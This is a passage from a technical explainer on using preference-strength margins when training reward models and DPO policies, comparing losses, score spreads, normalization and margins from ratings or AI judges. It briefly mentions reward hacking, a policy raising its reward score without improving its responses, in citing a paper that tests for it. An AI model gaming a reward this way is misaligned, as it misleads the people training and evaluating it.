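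The training set-up may also matter more than the loss. With all six losses, models trained on HelpSteer3 had a lower RewardBench average than those trained on HelpSteer2, even though HelpSteer3 has over four times as many pairs. The researchers trained for eight passes over the data, although NVIDIA's team had found that more than one pass over HelpSteer2-Preference caused overfitting and worse benchmark scores. The researchers chose the saved version with the best validation accuracy, which limits the effect of overfitting. But heavy overfitting could still favor the loss that resists it best, which might not be the best loss for a single pass.

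A convincing experiment would have to be much larger. If identical runs vary by 1.5 points, a study needs about 35 runs of each loss to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point. If they vary by only half a point, as runs of larger models may, four runs of each are enough.

The test set also needs to be larger. With RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is about 1.1 to 1.6 points, assuming that one model is right and the other wrong on 5 to 10% of pairs. Detecting a half-point gain like Llama 2's would take between 16,000 and 31,000 pairs.

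### What accuracy leaves out

Pairwise accuracy may also be the wrong measure of a margin, because it ignores preference strength. We can roughly estimate how much this matters from Llama 2's results by assuming that its top three categories had equal numbers of pairs, and weighting correct answers 3, 2 and 1 from strongest to weakest, with 0 for the bottom category. The model without a margin would then score 71.8%, the one with the small margin 72.7% and the one with the large margin 72.9%. The gains of 0.9 and 1.1 percentage points are about twice the gains in plain accuracy, but still small.

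RewardBench and RM-Bench have no human strength labels, so researchers can't calculate such a score on them. They could do so on HelpSteer3-Preference, whose validation pairs have strength categories. They could report accuracy for each category, as Meta did in 2023, and check whether the reward gap rises with the rated strength.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* similarly fitted thresholds to the gaps of finished reward models. On the training pairs, the margin model's gaps predicted the strength label to within one step 77.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the scaled loss and 51.6% for soft labels. So a margin seems to make the gaps follow the labels more closely. But on new pairs the margin model's lead over soft labels almost disappeared, probably because the model had partly memorized the training pairs.

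### What developers use now

Developers have not settled on a method. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce the ratings to chosen and rejected responses, and Meta trained Llama 3's reward model with the plain loss. Apple's 2025 report describes soft labels. NVIDIA, which collected the most detailed public strength ratings, has moved towards the generative judges described earlier, which it trains without a margin.

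If a developer already has strength ratings, weighting the loss by them is the easiest option to try, since it takes one extra multiplication and improved on the plain loss from both of NVIDIA's starting points. The published evidence for a fixed margin is weaker. The ordered logit loss did best in the 2026 experiments, but nobody has published a comparison with the plain loss that repeats the training runs and tunes both losses equally.

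## What do margins do to the spread of reward scores?

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, but a margin also widens the gap between their scores. Touvron and colleagues plotted the test-set scores of Llama 2 reward models trained with no margin, small margins and large margins. The margins pushed scores towards the extremes until they formed two separate peaks, and the split was sharper with the large margins. They warned that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a change, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), which they used in the last stage of training Llama 2's chat model.

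The two peaks may partly come from the scale of the scores. Meta's reward models pass each raw score through a sigmoid, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1. On that scale, a wider spread is enough to create two peaks. Suppose the raw scores follow a bell curve centered on zero. If their standard deviation is 1, the sigmoid scores have a single peak at 0.5. If it is 2, the sigmoid scores peak near 0.02 and 0.98, because the sigmoid squeezes high scores together near 1 and low ones near 0. The raw scores, which Meta used for PPO, could therefore have spread out without splitting into two groups.

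The peaks also don't cleanly separate good responses from bad ones. The large-margin model still ranked 37% of the test pairs in the wrong order. If the two responses in one of those pairs fall in different peaks, the worse response is in the upper peak.

Meta also compared the scores from its final reward models, which it trained with a margin, to human ratings of single responses on a seven-point scale. The average score rose with the rating, and Touvron and colleagues call the models well calibrated overall. But the average can rise this way even if the scores fall into two separate groups. If every response scored either 0.1 or 0.9, and the share scoring 0.9 rose smoothly from 10% at the lowest rating to 90% at the highest, the average would rise smoothly from 0.18 to 0.82, although no response had a middling score. Meta didn't publish the same check for a model trained without a margin.

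### When the size of a gap matters

Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores. *Whether or Where?* (October 2026) uses this property to build a test for reward hacking (raising the score without improving the response) that gives the same result after any change to the scores that preserves their order. Up to the fourth version of its chat model, Meta used only a method related to best-of-N, fine-tuning the model on the top-scoring samples. The spread of scores could matter much more once Meta added PPO.

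A fixed cut-off can make the spread matter even for best-of-N. Meta combined two reward models for PPO by using the safety score instead of the helpfulness score whenever the safety score was below 0.15. A raw safety score of −1 becomes 0.27 after the sigmoid, so the rule uses the helpfulness score. If training doubled every raw score, the same response would have a raw safety score of −2, which becomes 0.12, and the rule would use the safety score instead.

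Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy does depend on the gaps, and doubling them acts like halving β, the weight of the penalty. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a standard result for the best policy under this objective:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

The table applies the formula to three responses that start out equally likely. The last column subtracts the mean of the three scores and divides by their standard deviation.

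| Scores of A, B, C | β | A | B | C | Normalized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 2, 1.8, 0 | 1 | 51.2% | 41.9% | 6.9% | 0.82, 0.59, −1.41 |

All four rows rank the responses in the same order, so best-of-N would select the same response in each. Doubling the scores makes the policy favor A more strongly, and doubling β cancels this exactly. In the last row, B's score is close to A's, as it might be if the scores formed two peaks. The policy then gives B much more probability, and no choice of β restores the original probabilities.

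Training would reach these probabilities if it ran to completion. Meta's β was 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones. At 0.01, even the narrowest normalized gap in the table, 0.22, would eventually make A billions of times more likely than B. Meta stopped after 200 to 400 iterations, long before that could happen. In its set-up, the spread of scores probably had more effect on which responses got the largest updates during training than on the policy that training would eventually have reached.

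### What normalization removes

Meta whitened the raw scores before PPO to improve stability and balance them against the penalty. Whitening normally means subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. If a margin only doubled every score, whitening would remove its effect.

But a margin stretches some gaps more than others. In the earlier calculation for divided raters, a margin of 3 widens the best-fitting gap from 1.39 to 4.10 when 80% of raters agree, a factor of about 3, and from 0.41 to 2.32 when 60% agree, a factor of almost 6. Whitening can't undo this because it divides both gaps by the same number, so the disputed pair's gap remains exaggerated relative to the clearer pair's.

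Many developers now normalize reward scores separately for each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score and divides by their standard deviation. This removes differences in spread between prompts as well as any overall change of scale.

GRPO's normalization removes some of the differences that strength ratings are supposed to teach. Suppose a reward model trained with margins gives NVIDIA's two photosynthesis answers a gap of 1 and the two oxygen lists a gap of 4. If GRPO sampled just those two responses to each prompt, the normalized scores would be 1 and −1 for both prompts, so GRPO would encourage the "slightly better" answer as strongly as the "much better" one. With more responses per prompt, normalization preserves the relative spacing of their scores, but a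 prompt still doesn't get more weight when its responses differ more in quality.

*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning routes for self-driving cars, describes a case where dividing rewards by their standard deviation was harmful. Groups of candidate routes that included unsafe ones had a wider spread of rewards than safe groups, so the division gave the safety-critical groups less weight. The researchers divided by a fixed constant instead, which preserved the differences between groups. They still needed to scale up the rewards, which ran from 0 to 1. The standard deviation could not exceed 0.5, so dividing by it had at least doubled the reward signal, and without that boost the penalty for drifting would have dominated.

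Per-prompt normalization can also magnify noise. If four responses all fall in the upper peak and score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03, their normalized scores are the same as if they had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which describes training a model to write code for graphics chips, reports that training collapsed when tightly clustered rewards were magnified this way, and that no longer dividing by the standard deviation fixed the problem. Those rewards came from running the code rather than from a reward model, but the arithmetic is the same.

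Replacing each score with its rank among responses to the same prompt would remove the shape of the distribution too, but it would discard everything the reward model had learned about the size of the differences. *InfAlign* (2024) compares scores with ranks for 100 responses to each of ten prompts, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. For most prompts, the scores were far from evenly spread, and the pattern differed from prompt to prompt. Anthropic's labels don't include margins, so uneven spacing isn't unique to margin-trained models.

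### Does a wider spread harm the trained policy?

There is very little direct evidence. No published experiment seems to have trained reward models with and without margins from strength ratings, used both for reinforcement learning, and compared the resulting policies. Meta gave its warning as a reason for further work and reported no failure caused by the two peaks. Researchers have studied training stability with margins derived from an ensemble of reward models rather than from raters.

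A wider spread could even help training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studies reward variance, or how far apart a reward model scores the responses a policy is likely to give. It shows in theory that low variance can slow training, and according to *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025), experiments with GRPO confirmed this. But multiplying all scores by c multiplies their variance by c², so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. To help, a margin would have to separate likely responses better after that rescaling.

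The best evidence that the shape of the score distribution matters comes from an experiment without margins. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues replaced each score r with log σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of a reference response that is good enough. This keeps the responses in the same order and leaves the gaps between scores almost unchanged well below r₀, but shrinks them rapidly above it. For helpfulness, they set r₀ at about the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses to the same prompt.

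In the paper's example, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the raw scores multiply the policy's odds of producing the second response over the first by 10, while the transformed scores multiply them by only 1.01. Few readers would notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it accurately.

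In the PPO experiments, policies trained on the transformed scores won more comparisons for the same amount of drift from the starting model. The reward model and its ranking of responses were the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the spacing of the scores. This suggests a margin could do harm where it widens gaps between responses that are already good. The transformation might also undo some of that harm, but its justification assumes that σ(Δ) is the probability that raters prefer a response, which is no longer true after training with a margin.

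*SoliReward* (2025) comes closer to testing strength labels. It compares two reward models for AI-generated video, one trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and one that also learned from pairs labeled as ties. Their accuracy was similar, but the model trained with ties produced better results in reinforcement learning. It also gave the top-ranked samples smaller advantages, which are scores normalized within each group. The researchers argue that the plain loss creates outliers with very high scores, and that the policy then overfits to their unusual features.

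The advantages had already been divided by the standard deviation, so the ties must have changed the shape of the distribution and not only its scale. A margin can't keep the scores of two good responses close together the way a tie can. However, the tie labels also gave the second model extra information, and results for video may not carry over to text.

### Smaller errors or smaller scores?

The error analysis in *Beyond Binary Preferences* found fewer mistakes on RewardBench with the symmetric ordered logit loss than with the plain loss. It also compares the size of the mistakes. When a pair is ranked in the wrong order, the size of the mistake is the rejected response's score minus the chosen response's score. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

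| | Plain Bradley-Terry | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly ranked pairs | 433 | 282 |
| Mean error | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest error | about 20 | about 2.5 |
| Largest error divided by mean | 5.2 | 5.0 |

The paper measures errors in each model's own raw units, so a difference in scale could explain nearly all of the reduction in error size, including the 87% fall in the mean. The paper presents that fall as evidence of much better calibration, and concludes that the ordered logit model errs only on truly ambiguous pairs. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its mean error to 0.50 and its largest to about 2.6, almost the same as the ordered logit model's. The plain model would still make 433 errors, so scale can't explain why the ordered logit model makes fewer.

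The ordered logit loss probably produces a narrower spread of scores than the plain loss, because its penalty on large thresholds also limits the size of the scores. The plain loss has no thresholds to penalize. In a training run on HelpSteer3, the ordered logit loss kept held-out scores at roughly 0 to 2 for chosen responses and −1 to −2 for rejected ones.

The raw sizes do have some meaning. Under the plain loss, a gap of 3.83 corresponds to 98% confidence in the wrong answer, while a gap of 0.50 corresponds to 62%. The plain model was therefore badly overconfident on its errors. But a developer could correct general overconfidence by dividing the scores by a constant, without retraining the model or collecting strength ratings. For reinforcement learning, multiplying β by 7.6 would have the same effect.

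A fairer test would rescale both models first. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary users' conversations, does this with Platt scaling. It fits a and b in σ(a × gap + b) on half of the test pairs, then checks on the other half whether the resulting confidence matches the accuracy. A simpler option is to divide the mean gap on wrongly ranked pairs by the mean gap on correctly ranked ones. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio, which *Beyond Binary Preferences* doesn't report.

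The error comparison also leaves out the margin loss. The paper's test, which fits thresholds to finished reward models, gives some indication of how well calibrated a margin-trained model's score gaps are. The next table shows the average number of steps between the predicted and true strength labels.

| Loss | Training pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.99 | 2.18 |
| Scaled | 1.32 | 2.67 |
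| Soft label | 1.61 | 1.73 |

The margin model's gaps matched the labels best on the training pairs, but its error more than doubled on new ones. The soft-label model's error barely changed, perhaps because its loss is lowest at a finite gap, which stops the gaps on memorized pairs from growing. Training for one pass over the data, instead of the five used here, might make the mismatch much smaller. Developers who want to interpret the size of a margin-trained model's gaps should still calibrate them on pairs the model hasn't seen.

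## Can margins be derived from absolute ratings and other signals?

Many preference datasets have no strength labels, so margins must come from another source. If each response has an absolute rating, the obvious method is to subtract one rating from the other, so ratings of 4 and 2 give a margin of 2. Without human ratings, researchers have used AI judges, reward model scores, and signs of preference strength in the raters' behavior.

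### Subtracting one rating from another

HelpSteer2 is a good test of whether subtracting ratings gives accurate margins, because the same raters scored each response for helpfulness and then compared the two. The two kinds of label agree closely, but Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores.

Their other figures show how many pairs this affects. Response 2 had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and Response 1 in 33.9%, so the scores were equal in the remaining 26.8%. The table is calculated from these shares.

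| Helpfulness scores | Raters preferred one response | Preferences averaged to zero | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 65.8% | 7.4% | 73.2% |
| Equal | 12.2% | 14.6% | 26.8% |
| All | 78.0% | 22.0% | 100% |

Subtracting the ratings would give neither a winner nor a margin for 12.2% of the pairs, or about one in six of those with a real preference. It would also give a margin of at least 1 to the 7.4% of pairs where the raters' preferences cancelled out.

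Coarse steps explain part of the loss. On a five-point scale, responses worth 2.6 and 3.4 both get a 3, so the margin is 0. Responses worth 3.4 and 3.6 get a 3 and a 4, so the margin is 1, although the true difference is a quarter of that between the first pair. Two excellent responses also get a margin of 0 if both receive the top score, even if one is clearly better.

Rating responses separately can lose more information. A person who reads one answer has to judge it against a remembered standard, which varies between people and may drift during the day. Subtracting one score from the other cancels out a rater's strictness only if the same person rates both responses and is equally strict each time. Comparing answers can also expose errors. If two answers give different dates for a battle, at least one is wrong, but a rater who sees only one answer may not think to check. HelpSteer2's raters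 saw both responses while scoring them, so the loss is probably larger in datasets whose raters saw only one at a time.

Wang and colleagues tried converting ratings to preferences in early experiments and found the results "lackluster" for training Bradley-Terry models, though they give no figures. They suggest that people who rate responses individually have different expectations from people who rank them.

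The ratings themselves were good training data. NVIDIA's reward model, trained to predict the helpfulness ratings, scored higher on RewardBench than any of the Bradley-Terry models trained from the same base model on the direct preferences.

There is also a mathematical reason to predict ratings directly. A margin computed by subtracting one rating from another is a difference between two fixed numbers, one for each response. As shown earlier, a model trained with such a margin learns an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward plus those numbers. A developer who wants the model to learn the ratings can train it to predict them without the extra Bradley-Terry term.

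Ratings and comparisons can also be combined. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* takes the order of paintings from experts' comparisons and sets the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two statistical methods then produced scores that differed by an average of 0.157 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without those reference ratings. Differences between such scores would make finer margins than differences between whole-number ratings, although the study didn't use them as margins.

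### Strength grades from AI judges

AI judges can rate far more responses than people can. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, has AI scores for each response, so a developer can subtract one response's score from another's to get a margin, as with human ratings.

Other methods ask the judge for the preference strength directly. *INF Outcome Reward Model* gave GPT-4o pairs that already had a winner, had it grade the chosen answer as much better, better or slightly better, and used the grades as weights. All three grades favor the chosen answer, so a pair with the wrong winner still gets a positive strength.

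In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang had GPT-4 grade part of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data in four categories, close to Llama 2's, and used the grades as margins. Adding the margins raised a reward model's accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on Anthropic's test set, and from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had graded. These gains are slightly larger than the half point Llama 2 gained from human grades, but the paper reports only one result for each loss.

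AI judges' scores are often too close together for subtraction to give good margins. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had several models rate single responses and compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. On a scale from 1 to 10, the responses GPT-4 preferred often scored above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. The next table gives results for two judges on a scale from 1 to 5.

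| Judge | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Rejected response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |

With InternLM's scores, more than two thirds of the margins would be zero. When InternLM's two scores differed, they matched GPT-4's preference only 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while Llama's matched 87% of the time.

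One way to get a margin from a judge's ratings is to average all the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, instead of using only the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6, which gives a margin of 0.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that the average can separate responses that the most likely score leaves tied.

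Averaging doesn't make scores from different judges comparable. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models scoring solutions to research-level math problems used most of a ten-point scale, while two Qwen models mostly gave scores near 10. Rewording the prompt changed the GPT-OSS models' scores but hardly changed their rankings, with correlations above 0.9 after averaging 64 scores per solution. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), the judges' average scores covered a narrower range than workers' ratings, and one Llama judge gave almost the same score every time.

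*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that features of the rating scale, such as its width, number of steps and starting number, also have systematic effects on scores and calibration. Narrow scales and scales with a shifted starting point often caused the largest changes, while larger and stronger judges were less sensitive. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores can also bias the grade.

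Margins are more vulnerable to these effects than plain preferences are. If a new prompt halves every gap between scores, the winners stay the same, but every margin is halved. A developer can correct for that by rescaling each judge's gaps, but rescaling can't separate tied responses or undo bunching at one end of the scale.

### How stable AI comparisons are

Asking an AI judge to compare two responses directly avoids subtracting ratings, but the verdict can depend on which response comes first. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in AI responses, ran eight judges on the same comparisons in both orders. On average, 31.4% of verdicts changed when the order was reversed, either to the other response, or to or from a tie. Even the most consistent judge changed 24.4% of its verdicts.

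The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts 142 order-dependent verdicts on summary comparisons for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 329 for GPT-4o-mini and 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In 794 of those 908, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second-listed summary in both orders.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that inconsistent verdicts come mostly from pairs of similar quality, on which people also tend to disagree. A verdict that changes with the order of the responses could therefore mark a weak preference, and a developer could give such pairs a margin of zero. That would work poorly for a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, whose verdicts seem to change mainly because of position bias.

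A judge's confidence is not a reliable substitute for preference strength. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested models on the relevance of search results. The models were usually right when they picked a winner, but they often called a tie between a good passage and a bad one. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong. Conversely, judges can give decisive verdicts between responses that get almost equal scores when judged separately, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls the "pairwise–pointwise gap".

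Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, has a five-level scale on which either response can be better or much better, or the two can tie. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) studies scales with two, three and five levels, and how to combine verdicts from the two orders in which the responses can be shown. Suppose a judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 45% chance when it comes second. Taking a verdict from each order gives each response one win, so they tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives A a 67.5% chance, so A wins.

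On the three-level scale, averaging the probabilities before taking the most likely verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. Squared error rose slightly on both, so the verdicts were slightly worse estimates of the preference even though they were right more often. It would make more sense to derive a margin from the averaged probabilities than from a single verdict.

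Swap tests, such as the one in LLMAdBench, count how often the verdict changes between a win for A, a win for B and a tie. They don't measure whether a "much better" rating stays "much better" after the swap, and a margin depends on that.

Comparisons can still produce better scores than direct rating. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* trained a vision model on its own judgments of paintings. Training on its direct scores gave a rank correlation of 0.557 with the experts, and training on majority votes from its comparisons gave 0.628. Training on scores derived from comparing each painting with ten paintings from a fixed set of 50 gave the best result, 0.709.

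### When a model's own scores set the margins

A developer can also set margins without ratings by using a reward model's own score gaps, but this risks circularity. Suppose a reward model scores one response 3 points above another, and the developer sets the margin to 3. The gradient widening the gap rises from 0.05 with no margin to 0.5. Once the gap reaches 4, the margin becomes 4 and the gradient is still 0.5, so the gap keeps growing only because it was already wide. If the model overrates long responses, the pairs that a long response wins get the largest margins, which reinforces the error.

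Using several models and fixing the margins in advance reduces this problem. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, each in a different random order. The margin for a pair is the average of the ten gaps in score between the chosen and rejected responses. They also measured how much the ten models disagreed, but didn't use that in the margin.

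In Anthropic's training data, the average gap was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. In one such pair, with an average gap of −5.86, the user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the human rater chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of useful advice. The average gap was 9.16 for a pair in which the rater chose a refusal to give out a singer's home address over a response that provided one.

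An earlier version of the paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, checks the gaps against GPT-4's choices on validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of those with the most negative gaps. The gaps are therefore good for finding doubtful labels. This doesn't show that they measure how much better one response is than the other, since a small but obvious improvement would also produce high agreement.

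A negative margin reduces the effect of a doubtful label on training. For the study question, a margin of −5.86 reduces the size of the loss gradient from 0.5 to 0.003 when the two responses have equal rewards, so training does almost nothing to put the unhelpful response ahead. Both papers print the loss with the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so the results below make sense only if the code put it inside.

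The researchers also tried flipping the labels with the lowest average gaps, and replacing every label with a soft label equal to the sigmoid of the average gap. They then trained Llama-2-7B policies with PPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's responses with those of a policy trained with a plain reward model, on 100 prompts per test. The table lists wins, ties and losses, and then two benchmark scores.

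| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries, same domain | Summaries, new domain | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | – | – | – | 5.82 | 50.0 |
| Ensemble margin | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 65 / 10 / 25 | 49 / 15 / 36 | 6.11 | 53.8 |
| Flipped labels | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 | 53 / 12 / 35 | 6.22 | 55.2 |
| Ensemble soft labels | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 | 61 / 5 / 34 | 6.32 | 55.3 |

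The margin clearly helped with summaries from the same domain, but it produced as many losses as wins on helpfulness. On harmlessness, correcting labels produced three times as many wins as adding margins. Much of the benefit on Anthropic's data therefore seems to come from finding wrong labels.

The gain from the margin may not come from preference strength either. Each average gap is the difference between two responses' average scores, so this margin also comes from fixed numbers. In principle, the final reward model learns the ensemble's average score plus a new Bradley-Terry reward. Averaging ten models usually reduces noise, which could improve the result on its own. Using the ensemble's average score as the reward would test this.

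With the soft labels, the loss is lowest when the final model's gap equals the ensemble's average gap. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses doesn't change the loss, so the human label affects the final model only through the ensemble. This can correct isolated labeling mistakes. But all ten models learned from the same labels, so any bias they share passes to the final model.

### The average gap in a batch

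Qin, Feng and Yang set margins with the reward model being trained instead of an ensemble. In each batch of 128 pairs, they use the average gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards as the margin for pairs whose gap is below that average, and keep the plain loss for the rest. If the average is 1, the loss gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.52 for a pair with a gap of 0.9 and 0.25 for a pair with a gap of 1.1.

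The cut-off limits the circularity. If every pair had the batch average as its margin, a pair at the average would always get a push of 0.5, however wide its gap became. With the cut-off, the push on pairs at or above the average shrinks as their gaps widen, so the average is less likely to keep rising.

The paper describes the method as a way to estimate preference differences, but the method does almost the opposite of Llama 2's margin. Llama 2 sets the largest margins for strong preferences, while the batch average adds a margin only to the pairs that the model currently separates least, which include weak preferences and wrong labels.

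The method improved accuracy over the plain loss in all 30 comparisons, which covered five models and six datasets. The median gain was 0.7 points. The largest gain, 6.3 points, was for the smallest model on Anthropic's data, while Llama-7B-chat gained an average of only 0.4 points. These results support using the method to focus training on poorly separated pairs, but they are not evidence for margins based on preference strength.

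### Asking which preference is stronger

Labelers can also compare the preferences themselves. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) show a labeler two pairs, each with a known winner, and ask which preference is stronger. The idea comes from MACBETH, a decision-analysis method that builds a numerical scale from judgments about differences.

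In NVIDIA's two examples, a labeler would probably judge the preference on the oxygen list to be stronger than the one on photosynthesis. If the model currently has a gap of 0.8 on the photosynthesis pair, the oxygen pair gets a margin of 0.8. The label determines only which gap should be larger, because the size of the margin comes from the model's current gap on the photosynthesis pair.

The researchers apply this to DPO, so the gaps are differences in implicit reward. Three measures control the circularity:

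- Each update treats the margin as a fixed number. Otherwise training could lower the loss by shrinking or reversing the weaker preference instead of widening the stronger one.
- The margin must stay between zero and a maximum that the developer chooses. Without this limit, the loss fluctuated and could explode.
- The margin comes from a slowly updated copy of the policy, so it can't change suddenly.

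The developer still has to choose the maximum by hand, because the comparisons put the gaps in order without fixing their size.

In the main experiment, UltraFeedback's scores determined which preference was stronger. The experiment compared two ways of pairing preferences. Random pairing trains on the stronger preference and uses the weaker one only to set the margin, so the stronger half of the dataset gets three quarters of the training. Balanced pairing matches every preference with two weaker ones, so each gets equal training. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over six runs. UltraRM is a reward model that picks the better response, and AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge and adjusts for response length.

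| Method | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | UltraRM win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – | 11.7% |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score gap as margin | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score gap as weight | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Compared preferences, balanced | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
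| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Balanced pairing was much more accurate on UltraFeedback, but random pairing produced better responses. Chittepu and colleagues explain that balanced pairing gets more weak preferences right but fewer strong ones, which may be overfitting to noise.

Random pairing also beat using the score gaps directly, even though it used only their order. Its 1.1-point lead in UltraRM win rate is within the margin of error, but its leads on RewardBench and AlpacaEval 2 are clearer. One possible reason is that a gap of 2 in UltraFeedback scores may be far too large or too small for a DPO model's implicit rewards, whereas a margin taken from the model's own reward gaps is already on the right scale. The extra training on strong preferences may also help, although weighting by the score gap improved the generated responses much less.

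The researchers then had GPT-4.1-mini compare preferences sampled from a set of 5,000. The win rate as judged by UltraRM was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for the score-gap margin, with margins of error below 2 points. On AlpacaEval 2 the lead was only 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. RewardBench scores were similar for every method. UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback, and its judgments matched GPT-4.1-mini's on only 69% of 512 prompts, so they are limited evidence of quality.

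No people compared preferences in these experiments. A person would have to read two prompts and four responses to give one binary label, which is a lot of work. But the comparison is directly about which prompt has more at stake, which Whitfill and Slocum argue plain choices can't reveal.

### Ranking agreement and response times

People tend to choose faster and agree more often when a preference is strong. Both signals are easy to misread, since some people are slow and some prompts are long. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore use only the order of the signals within a group of comparisons, such as those made by one rater.

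Their loss ranks the comparisons in a group by strength, with a fixed value of zero at the bottom. For a group of two, let Δ₁ be the reward gap for the stronger preference and Δ₂ the gap for the weaker one. The loss is

−log [e^Δ₁ / (e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1)] − log [e^Δ₂ / (e^Δ₂ + 1)]

The second term is the plain Bradley-Terry loss for the weaker pair. The first equals −log σ(Δ₁ − m), where m = log(1 + e^Δ₂), so the stronger pair's margin is slightly larger than the weaker pair's gap, much as in Chittepu and colleagues' method.

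However, this loss can also narrow the weaker pair's gap. For a given stronger gap Δ₁, the loss is lowest when the weaker gap Δ₂ = ½ log(1 + e^Δ₁). If Δ₁ is 3, for example, the best Δ₂ is about 1.5. The fixed zero keeps the weaker preference from reversing. The ranking comes from outside the model, which limits the circularity. For a group with only one comparison, the loss is plain Bradley-Terry.

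In simulations where response times did depend on preference strength, the method needed 61 to 83% as much data as a plain Bradley-Terry model to match its performance. The researchers then trained reward models on MultiPref, which has four human labels per pair, and repeated the experiment 30 times.

- Ranking by agreement among the four raters raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over the plain loss. It matched the plain loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.
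- Ranking by stated strength, within each rater's own answers, gained 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).
- Ranking by response time did poorly, perhaps because raters also had to grade several qualities and justify their choices, which added to the recorded times.

Ranking pairs at random, as a control, also beat the plain loss on MultiPref's own test pairs when both trained for three passes, but not on RewardBench 2. The ranking loss itself therefore seems to reduce overfitting, but the gain on new kinds of prompts requires a useful signal.

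The result for agreement is the most convincing in this group because of the 30 repetitions and the random control. But agreement isn't the same as preference strength, and measuring agreement requires several raters for each pair. The plain baseline was trained on one combined label per pair. Training with the plain loss on all four votes would also have used information about how much the raters agreed, and might have achieved some of the same gain without any ranking.

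## How are strength ratings used in direct preference optimization?

Because DPO has no separate reward model, a margin goes straight into the policy's own loss:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

Here Δ is the gap in implicit reward, which is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios of policy probability to reference-model probability. A strongly preferred response therefore has to gain more probability, relative to the rejected response, than a weakly preferred one does.

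For a pair with β = 0.05, the reward gap reaches the margin m when the log-ratio difference is m / 0.05. The values in the third column hold if both responses have 365 tokens, about the median in HelpSteer3, and training raises the log-probability of one response as much as it lowers that of the other.

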